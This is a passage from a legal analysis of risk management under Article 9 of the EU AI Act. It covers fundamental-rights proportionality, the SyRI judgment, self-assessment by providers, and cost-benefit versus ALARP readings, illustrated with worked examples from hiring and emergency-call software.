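2. It must respect the essence of the right. In *Schrems* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications fails this step.
3. It must serve an aim of general interest or protect other people's rights. Finding reliable staff for public services probably qualifies.
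4. It must be necessary, so it has to help achieve the aim, and no less intrusive method may work equally well. The council would have trouble here, because it could ask for references instead.
5. It must be proportionate, which means that the benefit has to justify the seriousness of the interference.

A few rights cannot be balanced against other interests. Article 1 of the Charter declares human dignity inviolable, and Article 4 prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. A measure that violates either is unlawful however useful it is.

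| | Charter test | Judgement under Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Can whoever interferes with the right justify it? | Is the remaining risk acceptable? |
| Starting point | An interference, even without further harm | A known or reasonably foreseeable risk of harm |
| What may count in favour | Aims of general interest and other people's rights | Article 9 does not specify |
| Fixed limits | The essence of each right, and absolute rights | None in Article 9 itself |
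| Who decides | In a dispute, a court | The provider first, with authorities able to step in later |

The Act also uses the word "proportionate", but mostly in another sense. Mahler (2022) argues in *Between risk management and proportionality* that the 2021 proposal's risk tiers served mainly to keep a very broad definition of AI from burdening too many companies. Recital 26 of the final Act still explains the tiers in terms of proportionate rules. This kind of proportionality protects companies from excessive regulation. It is separate from the Charter's test, which protects people from excessive interference with their rights, and a rule can pass either test without passing the other.

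### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch court applied such a test to SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a government software system for detecting welfare and tax fraud. Several civil society groups sued the state, leading to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). The court applied Article 8(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), a treaty separate from EU law. The article's test for limits on private life resembles the Charter's, and the court interpreted it in light of principles from the Charter and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

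SyRI linked files from municipalities, the tax authority, benefit agencies and other public bodies. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including people's debts, pensions and housing. An agency replaced names with codes, and software compared the files with a risk model that gave points for suspicious signs. If the points reached a cut-off, analysts at the labour inspectorate examined the decoded data and decided whether the person was worth investigating. The resulting "risk report" could stay on a register for two years without anyone having to tell the person, and police and prosecutors could ask for it.

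The court accepted much of the government's case, agreeing that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the undisputed estimates, which included €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud, showed a pressing need. The claimants objected that SyRI projects had produced no results, but the court did not require the government to prove beforehand that the system worked. It also did not consider risk profiling unlawful in itself.

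SyRI failed because the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour. The court therefore could not check the government's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree. The government had used the system only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a danger that it would make connections based on low social status or an immigrant background. Analysts looked for false positives, but their method was also secret. People who did not know they had been reported could hardly defend themselves.

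The court also found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that SyRI could not use. Each participating body assessed whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it began. A steering group advised the minister, but its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The court therefore ruled that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal.

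Using people's data was already an interference that the government had to justify, so the court did not need to estimate how many people SyRI had wrongly flagged or find that the system had discriminated, and it did neither. A risk file on SyRI would probably have started with hazards such as a false report. Its author might have listed the analysts' review as a control, lowered the probability score and accepted the remaining risk. The court gave that review little weight because outsiders could not verify it.

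The judgment did not rule out a secret model if other legal safeguards made up for the secrecy. It also concerned legislation and a public authority, so it does not apply directly to a firm that sells hiring software to private employers. It comes from a court of first instance, though its reasoning does not depend on how advanced the software was.

### Whether a violation can have an acceptable level

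The GDPR requires organisations to assess risks to people's "rights and freedoms" before some kinds of data processing. In *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*, Yeung and Bygrave (2021) examine whether the idea of a risk to a right makes sense. Article 9 of the AI Act combines risk and rights in the same way, though their paper is not about that Act.

They illustrate conventional risk assessment with a water treatment that is toxic to fish. If a lake holds 100 fish and the projected loss is 20%, people can weigh the expected loss of 20 fish against the benefit of clean water. They argue that fundamental rights do not fit this pattern because these rights mark moral boundaries. A violation can affect more or fewer people, and reading five years of someone's diaries is a larger intrusion than reading one letter, but in their view every violation is still "a serious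 moral wrong".

Suppose the ranking firm discovers that its program lowers women's scores because they are women. This is unlawful discrimination whether four women or four hundred lose an interview. The number affects compensation and how urgently the firm must act, but not whether the discrimination is lawful. A provider using the Spanish supervisor's method could still give the problem a low risk score and do nothing more about it.

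The best objection is that proportionality also involves weighing. The Hague court discussed the "extent and seriousness of the interference" at length and weighed it against the cost of fraud. Interferences therefore have degrees, even if the verdict is only lawful or unlawful. Equality law works similarly for some forms of discrimination. Marking down career gaps hurts more women than men, but an employer may do it if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Whether the firm's program violates a right may thus depend on a judgement much like the one the critics want to avoid.

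The Charter test is more demanding than a general weighing of pros and cons. A measure fails if a less intrusive one would work equally well, and no benefit can justify violating the essence of the right. Whoever interferes with the right must justify doing so. An acceptability judgement could include all of these conditions, but Article 9 does not require it to.

A further objection is that violations differ in likelihood, even if they do not differ in degree. No recruiter, human or AI, can guarantee that every decision will be free of discrimination, so a rule against any chance of a violation would prohibit hiring altogether. Human rights law also takes likelihood into account. In *Soering v United Kingdom* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state may not extradite someone who faces a "real risk" of torture or inhuman treatment. The right against such treatment is absolute,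 yet it prevents extradition only when the risk reaches a certain level. Above that level, however, the benefits of extradition cannot justify it.

Yeung and Bygrave largely accept a role for risk and propose a way to reconcile it with rights. Processing that would clearly violate a fundamental right is unlawful and may not go ahead. Their example is a smart home assistant that continuously records everyone in the house and builds profiles for advertising. Where it is uncertain whether processing would violate a right, the organisation may have to adopt stricter safeguards as the probability and severity of a violation rise, and some projects should still not proceed.

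This reading fits Article 9 well, because EU courts interpret legislation in line with the Charter and so are unlikely to read "acceptable" as permitting a violation that the provider can foresee. If the ranking firm knows that its program unlawfully penalises women, it must remove the penalty before selling the program. If it finds an unexplained gap of four in a hundred between equally qualified men and women, the case is borderline, and the firm must still decide how much risk to leave. Many of the hard cases in hiring are probably like this, so the critics' argument rules out some options but does not provide a threshold for the rest.

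### Averages and individuals

Risk figures usually describe a population rather than the individual people who hold rights. One critic of the final Act, who otherwise favours regulating AI by risk, argues that risk analysis tends to average out individual differences and trade one interest against another across society. A good average can then hide very grave harm to a few people.

Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply for jobs, 100 of whom are deaf. Human recruiters wrongly reject 500 of them, including 5 deaf applicants. A program that ranks applicants wrongly rejects only 300, but 60 of those are deaf. The overall error rate falls from 5% to 3%, while the rate for deaf applicants rises from 5% to 60%. A provider that looks only at the total would conclude that the program has made hiring safer. Fewer errors for other applicants do not cancel a deaf applicant's claim to equal treatment.

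The criticism is right about total risk, but a provider can also calculate risk separately for each group. Article 9 lends some support to this approach, since it requires providers to judge each hazard and, where appropriate, consider vulnerable groups. A provider that did this with data on disability would find the problem.

Separate figures for each group help less with people who belong to no obvious group, or to several at once. Someone whose CV the program misreads for a reason nobody has thought of will not appear in any table. Courts can consider that person's case individually, but do not always do so. In the SyRI case, the court reviewed the legislation as a whole and dismissed the claims of two individuals because they could not show that the system had processed their data.

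### A product law with a rights objective

The critics also question whether the EU chose the right kind of law. The EU may legislate only where the treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power to harmonise the protection of fundamental rights. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to remove obstacles to trade in the internal market. Some of its rules on biometrics in law enforcement rest on Article 16, which covers data protection.

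Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, warn that these foundations may be too weak for rules on the public sector or for aims unrelated to the market, and that someone could ask the courts to annul parts of the Act. The Court of Justice set a precedent in 2000 when it annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising, because Article 114's predecessor did not support so broad a ban.

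The same court has since allowed laws under this power to pursue public health, as long as they genuinely improve the internal market. Marušić, in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, sees a wider change, in which the EU uses Article 114 to build a regulated market that includes the protection of rights. Vargas and De Gregorio describe a related shift from risk regulation based mainly on scientific evidence to one based increasingly on constitutional values such as rights and democracy. On this account, a market law can properly protect applicants from discrimination. Different national rules on hiring software could well obstruct trade, so the Act has a plausible connection to the market.

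That may save the Act in court, but it does not show that product-safety methods work for protecting rights. In *The EU AI Act*, which discusses the final Act, Almada and Petit (2025) argue that product safety and fundamental rights are separate legal traditions, and that combining them can fail if lawmakers ignore their structural differences. In another version of the article, they warn that the combination may deliver too little of both safety and rights protection.

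Rights violations depend more on context than physical hazards do. A laboratory can test whether a kettle overheats, and the result will be much the same in every kitchen. Whether the ranking program violates a right depends on who uses it, for which job and with what justification. An employer might be able to justify a test of recent experience for a surgeon but not for a receptionist. The firm sells the same program for both posts, perhaps without knowing which one an employer is filling. Article 9 partly deals with this by tying the assessment to the intended purpose, so a firm could limit its program to certain jobs.

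The market basis may also prevent a member state that considers the accepted level of risk too high from setting a lower one. Smuha and Yeung point out that the Act aims for maximum harmonisation, so member states generally cannot fill its gaps with national laws. Article 2(11) lets them adopt rules that protect workers better when employers use AI, but it is not obvious that this covers job applicants.

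### Leaving the judgement to providers

Smuha and Yeung question whether providers should decide which risks to rights are acceptable. A provider's view of a risk may differ sharply from that of the people who bear it. In their chapter on the final Act, they find that it kept the main flaws of the 2021 enforcement scheme. They add that most of the other high-risk requirements ensure that a system works as the provider claims, which is useful but does not directly protect anyone's rights. For example, a program that ranks applicants can work exactly as documented and still treat them unlawfully.

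Yeung and Smuha also doubt that providers have the necessary knowledge. Yeung was a member of the expert group behind the 2019 guidelines, and Smuha was its coordinator. When they tried out the group's checklist with organisations, most respondents were mystified that they had to consider fundamental rights at all. Practice may have improved since then, and a firm can hire a lawyer, but an engineer who can explain every error in a ranking may still not know when a difference between two groups becomes unlawful.

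In this arrangement, which scholars of regulation call meta-regulation, the law sets broad goals, companies build internal controls to meet them, and authorities supervise the controls. The usual defence is that a company understands its own systems best. That is convincing for technical faults, but the ranking firm has no special insight into what applicants should have to tolerate.

Smuha and Yeung cite a comparison of toy safety by Larson and Jordan as evidence against self-assessment. Over two years, toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers mostly certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires an independent check. But recalls also depend on how hard authorities look for dangerous toys. A dangerous toy is also easier to recognise than a biased ranking, so recall figures are weak evidence of how often self-assessed software would violate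 rights.

An outside check does not necessarily solve the problem. A reputable German notified body certified the breast implants of the French company PIP, which had filled them with industrial silicone. About 40,000 women in France received them. Under the procedure PIP had chosen, the notified body audited the company's quality management system and did not have to inspect the implants. An auditor who read only the ranking firm's risk file could miss discrimination in the same way.

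Oxford Law Blogs (2025) contrasts the Act with environmental laws that require a public decision before a project begins. Under the Act, no authority routinely decides beforehand whether someone may use a system. Such a decision would let applicants object while the system could still change. It would also take time and money, and the authority would need expertise in both software and rights.

### What existing rights law can and cannot do

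A provider's finding that a risk is acceptable does not make the use of its system lawful. Under Recital 63, classifying a system as high-risk does not imply that it complies with other EU or national law, and Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR in force. A rejected job applicant can still bring a discrimination claim against an employer whose ranking program meets every requirement of Article 9. Smuha and Yeung expect the GDPR, the Charter and the ECHR to matter even more than the Act in protecting fundamental values from AI.

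The risk duty adds to rights law rather than replacing it, so it is less dangerous than some of the criticism suggests. It could still do indirect damage, because an employer may take a CE mark as proof that a program is fair, and a firm that has documented an "acceptable" risk may stop looking for unlawful effects.

Existing law also has gaps that Article 9 could help fill. The Charter mainly binds public bodies, and as Yeung and Bygrave note, it has been extended to private companies slowly and inconsistently. Equality law and the GDPR bind private employers, but an applicant's discrimination claim is normally against the employer that rejected her, not the firm that trained the program. Article 9 applies to that firm, which is best placed to remove the bias, and applies before the first employer buys the program.

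Without duties of this kind, people often have to defend their rights after the harm has begun. The SyRI legislation took effect in January 2014, and the claimants sued in March 2018. They won in February 2020, six years after the law took effect, and they had the support of organisations and lawyers. The GDPR requires an assessment in advance when data processing is likely to pose a high risk. The Dutch government had made one for the legislation, before the GDPR applied, but none for the five individual SyRI projects, and the court did not accept its explanation for leaving them out. An early duty is therefore useful only if someone carries it out properly and someone else can check the result.

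The Act also may not have covered SyRI. Smuha and Yeung note that the Act's definition of AI seems to exclude traditional rule-based systems, and the government described SyRI as a simple decision tree. The right to private life applied whether or not SyRI counted as AI.

### What the critics want instead

None of these critics asks the EU to abolish risk management for high-risk AI. Yeung and Bygrave would keep risk assessment under the GDPR but would not allow a clear violation to go ahead. Almada and Petit suggest adjusting the text and spirit of the Act. The critic who objects to averages thinks a risk-based approach is right for AI in general, but that it is hard to reconcile with rights and needs additional rules.

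Smuha and Yeung welcome the move to binding obligations and object mainly to who applies them. Their criticism suggests a need for independent scrutiny and a larger role for human rights experts, although they do not set out a complete alternative. Giving the decision to a public authority would address their concern about self-interest. The authority would still need a way to decide borderline cases, and a court would review only the decisions that someone challenged.

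Supplementing the risk duty would mean that the ranking firm asks whether the system treats women unlawfully before it estimates the risk. The firm would first find out why women reach the shortlist less often. If the cause is a penalty for career gaps that has nothing to do with the job, the firm would remove the penalty, however low its risk score. If careful testing does not reveal the cause, the firm would have to estimate how likely the difference is to be unlawful and how badly it would affect the women concerned.

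## Whether the Act lets cost and benefit count

A provider that has removed every clear violation of rights from its system still has to decide how far to reduce the remaining risks. Lawyers disagree about whether it may consider cost and the system's usefulness, which are separate questions. A cost–benefit test helps the provider choose safeguards. A risk–benefit test compares the whole system's remaining risk with the good it does, which helps the provider decide whether to sell it at all. One test can apply without the other. Under EU medical device law, for instance, the benefit to patients counts, but the Commission has refused to let manufacturers weigh their own expenses.

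Article 9 of the final Act mentions neither cost nor benefit, so both sides have to argue from other words.

### The argument for counting cost

The Münster law professor who proposed the marginal-cost rule begins with the search for risks. Providers have to identify only "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and in negligence law "reasonable" care is what a prudent person would take, which does not include testing forever. This part of the argument is convincing because the Act itself uses the word "reasonably", but it concerns how hard a provider must look for risks, not how far it must reduce the ones it finds.

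The argument has less textual support when it comes to reducing risks. Article 9 requires "appropriate and targeted" measures, and the Münster article concedes that this phrase sets no threshold. The legislators dropped the 2021 standard, "as far as possible", from Article 9, which shows that they wanted a different standard but not which one. The Münster article therefore relies on the Act's purpose. Article 1 lists "supporting innovation" among the Act's aims, and a provider that had to pay for safeguards costing more than the harm they prevent might abandon a useful system.

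That is a real danger, but Article 1 also commits the Act to a "high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights. Chapter VI is devoted to supporting innovation and provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can develop systems under an authority's supervision. A court could conclude that the legislators supported innovation there and left Article 9 strict.

Paragraph 3, which confines Article 9 to risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce, is probably a better basis for the argument. Fraser and Bello y Villarino saw the Council's draft of this limit as an attempt to keep the burden on providers proportionate to the risk. It seems natural to say that a provider cannot reasonably adopt a ruinously expensive safeguard.

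If paragraph 3 took cost into account, a serious fault that was too expensive to fix would fall outside Article 9 altogether, because the paragraph does not weigh cost against harm. Under a cost–benefit test, the harm would still count and might keep the system off the market. Anyone who reads cost into paragraph 3 has to explain why that reading should not exclude such faults.

Recital 64 states that the measures providers adopt to meet the high-risk requirements should be "proportionate and effective". EU courts also apply a general principle of proportionality when they interpret companies' legal duties. Both suggest that cost can matter at some point, but neither suggests that a provider may omit a safeguard just because it costs slightly more than it saves.

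### What "technically feasible" excludes

The other side can point to Article 9(5)(a), which requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". In ordinary language, a safeguard can be technically feasible even if it is far too expensive.

Article 50(2) also supports this reading. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that machines can detect it. The marking must be effective and reliable as far as is "technically feasible", taking into account, among other things, "the costs of implementation". If technical feasibility already included cost, there would have been little need to mention cost separately. The mention of cost could merely explain what feasibility means, but it would then be odd that Article 9, which deals with graver risks, has no such explanation.

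The drafting history supports the same reading, though less clearly. Under the Parliament's amendments, published on EUR-Lex, paragraph 4 would have called for an "appropriate and proportionate implementation" of the requirements. The final text has "an appropriate balance" instead. Negotiators dropped several of the provisions that Fraser and Bello y Villarino hoped would soften "technically feasible", including the word "reasonably" in the test for residual risk, but kept the Council's limit in paragraph 3.

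The Münster article answers that "technically feasible" only makes clear that providers should build safety into the design, and that the word "acceptable" sets the standard for how much safety is needed. This reading fits the order of measures in paragraph 5, where design comes before controls and instructions. It does not fit the words "in as far as", which describe an extent and would be unnecessary if the clause only meant that providers should start with design.

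If the duty to do everything technically feasible ended once a risk was acceptable, a provider could avoid the problem by considering cost when deciding which risks are acceptable. But the wording of paragraph 5 slightly favours treating that duty as separate from the duty to make risks acceptable.

*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, an article on the final text, takes a middle position. It reads the British ALARP standard, with its test of gross disproportion, into Article 9. This conclusion is sensible and fits Recital 64, but the argument for it is weaker. The article treats "as far as possible", which still appears in Article 15 for systems that go on learning after sale, as equivalent to ALARP. The Commission rejected that equivalence for medical devices, and the Act contains no phrase like "grossly disproportionate".

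Under the present wording, a provider has a weak case for refusing a feasible design measure because it costs slightly more than it saves. The case is much better if the measure costs eighty times the value of the harm it would prevent, since the provider can argue from proportionality and from the word "reasonably" in paragraph 3. In practice this is close to ALARP, although the legislators did not adopt it.

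### Whether benefits count

The critic of the final Act who objects to averaging risks across a population also faults the Act for containing no risk–benefit analysis. The critic argues that people take risks to gain something, so the acceptability of a risk can't be judged from the possible harm alone. A law that ignores gains also overlooks the harm of going without a useful system.

The critic faults the Act for leaving benefits out. The critic believes the legislators meant to balance reducing risk against the costs of regulation, and would like the Commission and the standards bodies to restore that balance when they put the Act into practice. The Münster article cites the critic for the view that the Act does not permit a risk–benefit test, but the critic is more cautious about medical devices and calls the position there unclear.

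Article 7 requires the Commission to consider benefits when it changes the list in Annex III, so the claim that benefits never count under the Act is slightly overstated. This requirement came from the Parliament's amendment 253. Amendment 273, from the same vote, would have required providers to weigh safeguards against a system's benefits, but it did not become law.

Opponents of a risk–benefit test can cite this pair in their favour. The legislators mentioned benefits where a public body makes the decision and left them out where a company does. A plausible reason is that a company will usually think well of its own product. However, amendment 273 concerned only the choice of safeguards, so its rejection gives a court little evidence on whether a provider may consider benefits when it judges the residual risk of the whole system.

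The word "acceptable" leaves more room for that judgement than "technically feasible" does, because people normally judge whether a risk is acceptable in light of some purpose. A one-in-a-hundred chance of serious injury may be acceptable in a life-saving operation but is clearly unacceptable in a toy. The Münster article relies on this open meaning, although it acknowledges that the structure of the rules on high-risk AI may count against this reading.

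The case for considering benefits is therefore stronger than the case for a full cost–benefit test when a provider judges the whole system, but it is the weaker of the two when the provider chooses design measures. Asking only whether Article 9 permits "economic analysis" misses this difference.

### Two laws for one medical device

The question is most pressing for AI medical devices, because the Medical Device Regulation requires known and foreseeable risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient or user. Most AI devices that need approval from a notified body are high-risk systems under the AI Act, so they must also satisfy Article 9.

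Suppose a program plans radiotherapy. Out of every 100 patients, it saves 30 who would otherwise have died and seriously injures 2 through dose errors. Under medical device law, the manufacturer can weigh the 30 lives saved against the 2 injuries. If Article 9 excludes benefits, the manufacturer has to judge the 2 injuries acceptable on their own, which is much harder to justify.

The critic also gives the example of opaque AI systems, such as deep neural networks, that are more accurate than systems whose reasoning a doctor can follow. Device law lets a manufacturer accept the opacity if the benefits outweigh it, but the critic finds no clear answer in the AI Act. This case may be easier to resolve, because if the transparent program misses five more tumours in every hundred, those missed tumours are themselves a risk to health. The manufacturer can then compare one risk with another without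 mentioning benefits, and paragraph 4 requires it to consider how the Act's requirements affect each other. The radiotherapy case is different because the disease that would have killed the 30 patients is not a risk that the program poses.

The official guidance does not resolve the conflict. MDCG (2025) is a set of questions and answers issued jointly by the member states' coordinating group for device law and the AI Board, its equivalent for the AI Act. It describes the two laws as applying simultaneously and complementing each other. Under this approach, a manufacturer may combine its testing and paperwork but must comply fully with both laws, so meeting the device law's standard does not automatically satisfy Article 9.

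The answer on risk management tells manufacturers to address risks that they can "reasonably" mitigate, but does not explain the word or mention benefits. A later answer, on cybersecurity, refers to "an adequate balance between benefit and risk", but only as a requirement of device law. The answer on human oversight adds to the uncertainty by listing measures in the same order as device law, beginning with reducing risks "as far as possible".

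MDCG accepts that a safeguard can itself be dangerous. Its example is a highly autonomous surgical system, whose software should not let a person intervene in a critical part of the operation if that would put the patient at risk. On this view, more oversight is not always safer, though this too is a comparison between risks.

The guidance is not binding, and it allows for later guidance from the Commission. A court would probably hesitate to read Article 9 as cancelling the device law's balancing of benefit against risk for every AI device, since the legislators never announced such a change. That would favour counting benefits to patients. But it would not follow that the maker of a CV-ranking program could count employers' convenience, because the benefits that count under device law are mainly those to the people treated.

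Legislators could also remove the overlap. During the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, the Parliament proposed moving the device laws from Section A to Section B of Annex I, where the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that negotiators rejected this in the final compromise. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe regrets the outcome and argues that a second set of duties adds burden without improving safety. Manufacturers have an obvious interest in that argument, but it would be stronger still if the two laws turned out to set different thresholds.

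A separate proposal would do the same by revising the device laws. The Commission proposed this on 16 December 2025 (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Osborne Clarke explains that if the legislators adopt it, the high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to AI medical devices. Otherwise, manufacturers must comply with both the Act and the device laws from 2 August 2028.

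### An example with emergency calls

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A company sells software that sorts emergency calls by urgency, a use listed in Annex III. Each year the software gives some urgent calls too low a priority, and 40 people suffer serious harm because help comes late. The example values each person's harm at €250,000.

The company can add four safeguards, each on top of the ones before:

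- A: retrain the software on more recordings.
- B: have it pass uncertain calls to a person.
- C: retrain and test it on callers who speak the local language poorly.
- D: have a second, independently built system check every call.

The costs below are annual, and each row shows only what the new safeguard adds.

| Safeguard | Cost | Harms left | Harms prevented | Value of harms prevented | Cost ÷ value |
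|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €0.5m | 20 | 20 | €5m | 0.1 |
| B | €1.5m | 12 | 8 | €2m | 0.75 |
| C | €3m | 8 | 4 | €1m | 3 |
| D | €20m | 7 | 1 | €0.25m | 80 |

Under a cost–benefit test, the company adopts only the safeguards with a figure below 1 in the last column, which are A and B. If a cost is grossly disproportionate when it exceeds five times the value of the harm, ALARP also requires C, but not D. The narrow reading of "as far as possible" (AFAP) requires all four, because D still prevents one harm. A strict reading of "technically feasible" also requires all four, since D is a matter of design and the company knows how to build it.

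Before the software arrived, human call handlers sorted the calls alone, and their mistakes caused 30 serious harms a year. Each stopping point improves on that:

| Rule | Stops after | Total cost of safeguards | Harms left | Fewer harms than with human sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost–benefit | B | €2m | 12 | 18 |
| ALARP, factor of 5 | C | €5m | 8 | 22 |
| AFAP, narrow reading | D | €25m | 7 | 23 |

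The economic argument for stopping after B is that it gives the lowest combined cost of safeguards and harm. The safeguards cost €2 million and the remaining harm is valued at €3 million, for a total of €5 million, compared with €7 million after C. But C spares four people a year from serious harm, and the extra cost falls on a company that chose to sell the software.

The argument against D is much stronger. If the expense drove the company out of the market, callers would go back to human sorting, with its 30 harms a year. The law would then have caused 22 harms in trying to prevent one more. This argument assumes that the company would withdraw. If fifty emergency services shared the cost of D, each would pay €400,000 a year, which some might be willing to do.

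Now suppose that the second system delays every call while it checks the first one's answer, and that the delay seriously harms 5 people. Safeguard D then prevents one harm and causes five, which raises the total from 8 to 12, so a risk–benefit rule like the one in device law would let the company leave it out.

A supporter of AFAP can reach the same result if the delay counts as a risk, because D would then increase the overall risk, and no sensible version of the rule requires that. The supporter would have to insist on D only if they considered wrongly sorted calls in isolation, but Article 9 requires a judgement on the overall residual risk as well as on each hazard.

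The two rules differ when a safeguard makes the system less useful without hurting anyone. If D only meant that the call centre needed more staff to answer the same number of calls, that would not count under the narrow reading of AFAP. A risk–benefit rule would let the company consider it, although preventing one extra harm each year might still matter more.

The comparison with human sorting also shows why a risk–benefit test needs to be paired with a rule for choosing safeguards. Without safeguards, the software causes 40 harms, ten more than human sorting, so it should fail the test unless it has another large benefit. With A alone it causes 20, which is already fewer than human sorting. A company that only had to show an improvement could stop there, even though adding B would spare eight more people at a reasonable cost.

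If benefits may not count, the company has to ask whether 8 serious harms a year are acceptable in themselves. Many people would say no, and the software would stay off the market while human sorting continued to cause 30. The company could avoid this result by treating the old practice as the baseline for measuring risk instead of counting the improvement as a benefit. Article 9 concerns the risks that a system "can pose", and software that replaces something more dangerous arguably poses no additional risk overall. However, some of the 8 harms may fall on callers whom a person would have understood, and the software leaves those callers worse off.

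### What the totals leave out

The tables give every harm equal weight, but it matters who suffers it. Suppose all four people whom C protects speak the local language poorly. The cost–benefit test then leaves one group of callers exposed because protecting them is expensive. That could be discrimination, and the company cannot rule it out by showing that the total has fallen from 30 to 12.

The value of €250,000 is an assumption made for the example, and the outcome depends on it. If each harm is valued at €150,000, preventing eight harms with B is worth only €1.2 million, so the cost–benefit test requires only A, and 20 people are still harmed. At €800,000, preventing four more harms with C is worth €3.2 million, and the test requires C. The higher figure is not excessive if many of the harms are deaths, since the British checklist for industrial safety valued a prevented death at £1.25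 million in 2004.

The company pays for the safeguards, so it has a reason to prefer the lower value. If it also chooses the value, it can decide how many people its software may harm while appearing only to do arithmetic. Callers would probably choose a different value, and Article 9 does not specify which one to use.

The factor of 5 is also an assumption. With a factor of 2, ALARP would stop after B, like the cost–benefit test. Even with a factor of 10, the highest in the British nuclear inspectors' rules of thumb, ALARP would not require D. The result for C therefore depends on the chosen numbers, though the result for D is fairly secure.

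### What would settle the dispute

Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of Article 9. A case would probably begin with a provider challenging an order to change or withdraw its system, and the national court could then refer the question to the Court. The Court does not appear to have ruled yet, and a ruling would be surprising at this stage because no provider has to comply with Article 9 before 2 December 2027. The Court usually takes well over a year to answer a reference, so a ruling before 2029 is unlikely.

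Guidance could come sooner from the Commission, which has yet to publish its guidelines on the obligations for high-risk systems. These would not bind the courts, but national authorities would probably follow them. The Commission could use them to explain when a safeguard is disproportionately expensive and whose benefits a provider may count. But guidelines cannot change the law, so if "technically feasible" excludes cost, they cannot allow providers to consider it. The Commission's position is also hard to predict because it earlier refused to let device makers consider economics.

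An amendment would be the clearest solution. Legislators could have amended Article 9 in 2026, but the Digital Omnibus left it unchanged, as the European Commission's online edition of the Act shows. The proposed revision of the medical device laws would deal with the conflict only for those devices.

In the meantime, the emergency-call company must adopt A and B on any of these readings. It could safely leave out C only if a court accepted the economic reading, so a cautious company would pay the €3 million. It has a reasonable defence for leaving out D, particularly if it has recorded that D costs eighty times the value of the harm prevented and explained where that value came from.

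## Whether harm to fundamental rights can be measured

The emergency-call example used a value of €250,000 for every serious harm, which reduced much of the decision to arithmetic. There is no agreed figure for losing a job because of a disability. But the firm that sells the CV-ranking program still needs a scale for risks to applicants' rights, because if it can't tell whether one risk is larger than another, it can't tell whether either is small enough to accept.

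In its impact assessment for the 2021 proposal, the Commission stated that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note this but argue that the final Act leaves room for a weaker kind of measurement, an ordinal scale. This ranks harms, for example as "low", "medium" or "high", without fixing the distances between them. Measurements in euros or days in hospital do fix those distances, so €200 is twice €100. Courts grade the seriousness of an interference whenever they test its proportionality, though lawyers who hold that violations have no degrees may object even to an ordinal scale.

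### Probability, severity and their combination

A provider can interpret each part of the Act's definition of risk in its own favour.

The probability of harm depends on which event the provider counts. Suppose the ranking program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of rejecting any given applicant for a reason connected with disability, and handles 10,000 applications a year. The harm is very unlikely in any single application, but almost certain to happen during the year, to about ten people. Both descriptions are correct, so Gasiola and colleagues recommend giving estimates under several interpretations.

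Scarce data make the problem worse. If the firm tests the program on 20 qualified deaf applicants and it rejects none of them, a simple frequency estimate puts the probability of wrongful rejection at zero. But a program that wrongly rejects one in twenty would also reject none of the 20 more than a third of the time. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a provider who estimates probability this way has a reason to collect less data. A cautious provider would use the upper end of the range consistent with its data.

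Severity is even harder to measure, because privacy harms often leave no visible trace, people feel the same loss differently, and one program can influence millions of later decisions. Courts sometimes award money for violations of rights. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent outside the EU. That sum compensates one person after the violation, and it would be odd to read it as permission to repeat the transfer whenever the Commission gains more than €400.

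The usual way to combine the two is expected risk:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

For each possible harm E, the provider multiplies its probability P(E) by its severity s(E), then adds up the results. This works only if the differences between severity scores are meaningful. The total can also hide rare but grave harms. A one-in-10,000 chance of a harm with a severity of 5,000 adds 0.5 to the total, the same as a 50% chance of a harm with a severity of 1.

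Gasiola and colleagues prefer to combine a "severity-first" approach with a balancing of benefits and regulatory costs. Under severity-first, an assessor starts with the severity of possible harms and gives most attention to the gravest, even if they are unlikely. They find this order in the Act, which, for instance, bans most live facial recognition by police in public places regardless of how likely harm is in a particular case. However, this evidence concerns how the legislators sorted systems into tiers. Article 9 applies once a system is already in the high-risk tier, and it does not require providers to put severity first. The approach is a sensible precaution even so, because multiplying severity by probability can make a grave but unlikely violation of rights look like a small risk.

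### Methods for rating risks to rights

Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, proposes a model for the final Act that rates each right separately. Assessors use an ordinal scale to rate four things:

- the probability of harm
- exposure, or how many of the people concerned the harm would reach
- the gravity of the harm
- the effort needed to reverse it

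Probability and exposure together determine the likelihood of harm, and gravity and effort determine its severity. Likelihood and severity are then combined into an index for the right in question.

The ranking firm might apply this to how its program marks down applicants for career gaps. It could rate the probability of an unfair penalty as high and exposure as medium, since most applicants have no long gap. Gravity might be medium, but the effort to reverse the harm would be high, because rejected applicants seldom learn the reason. If the firm judges that these ratings amount to high likelihood and high severity, non-discrimination gets a high index, and privacy gets a separate index.

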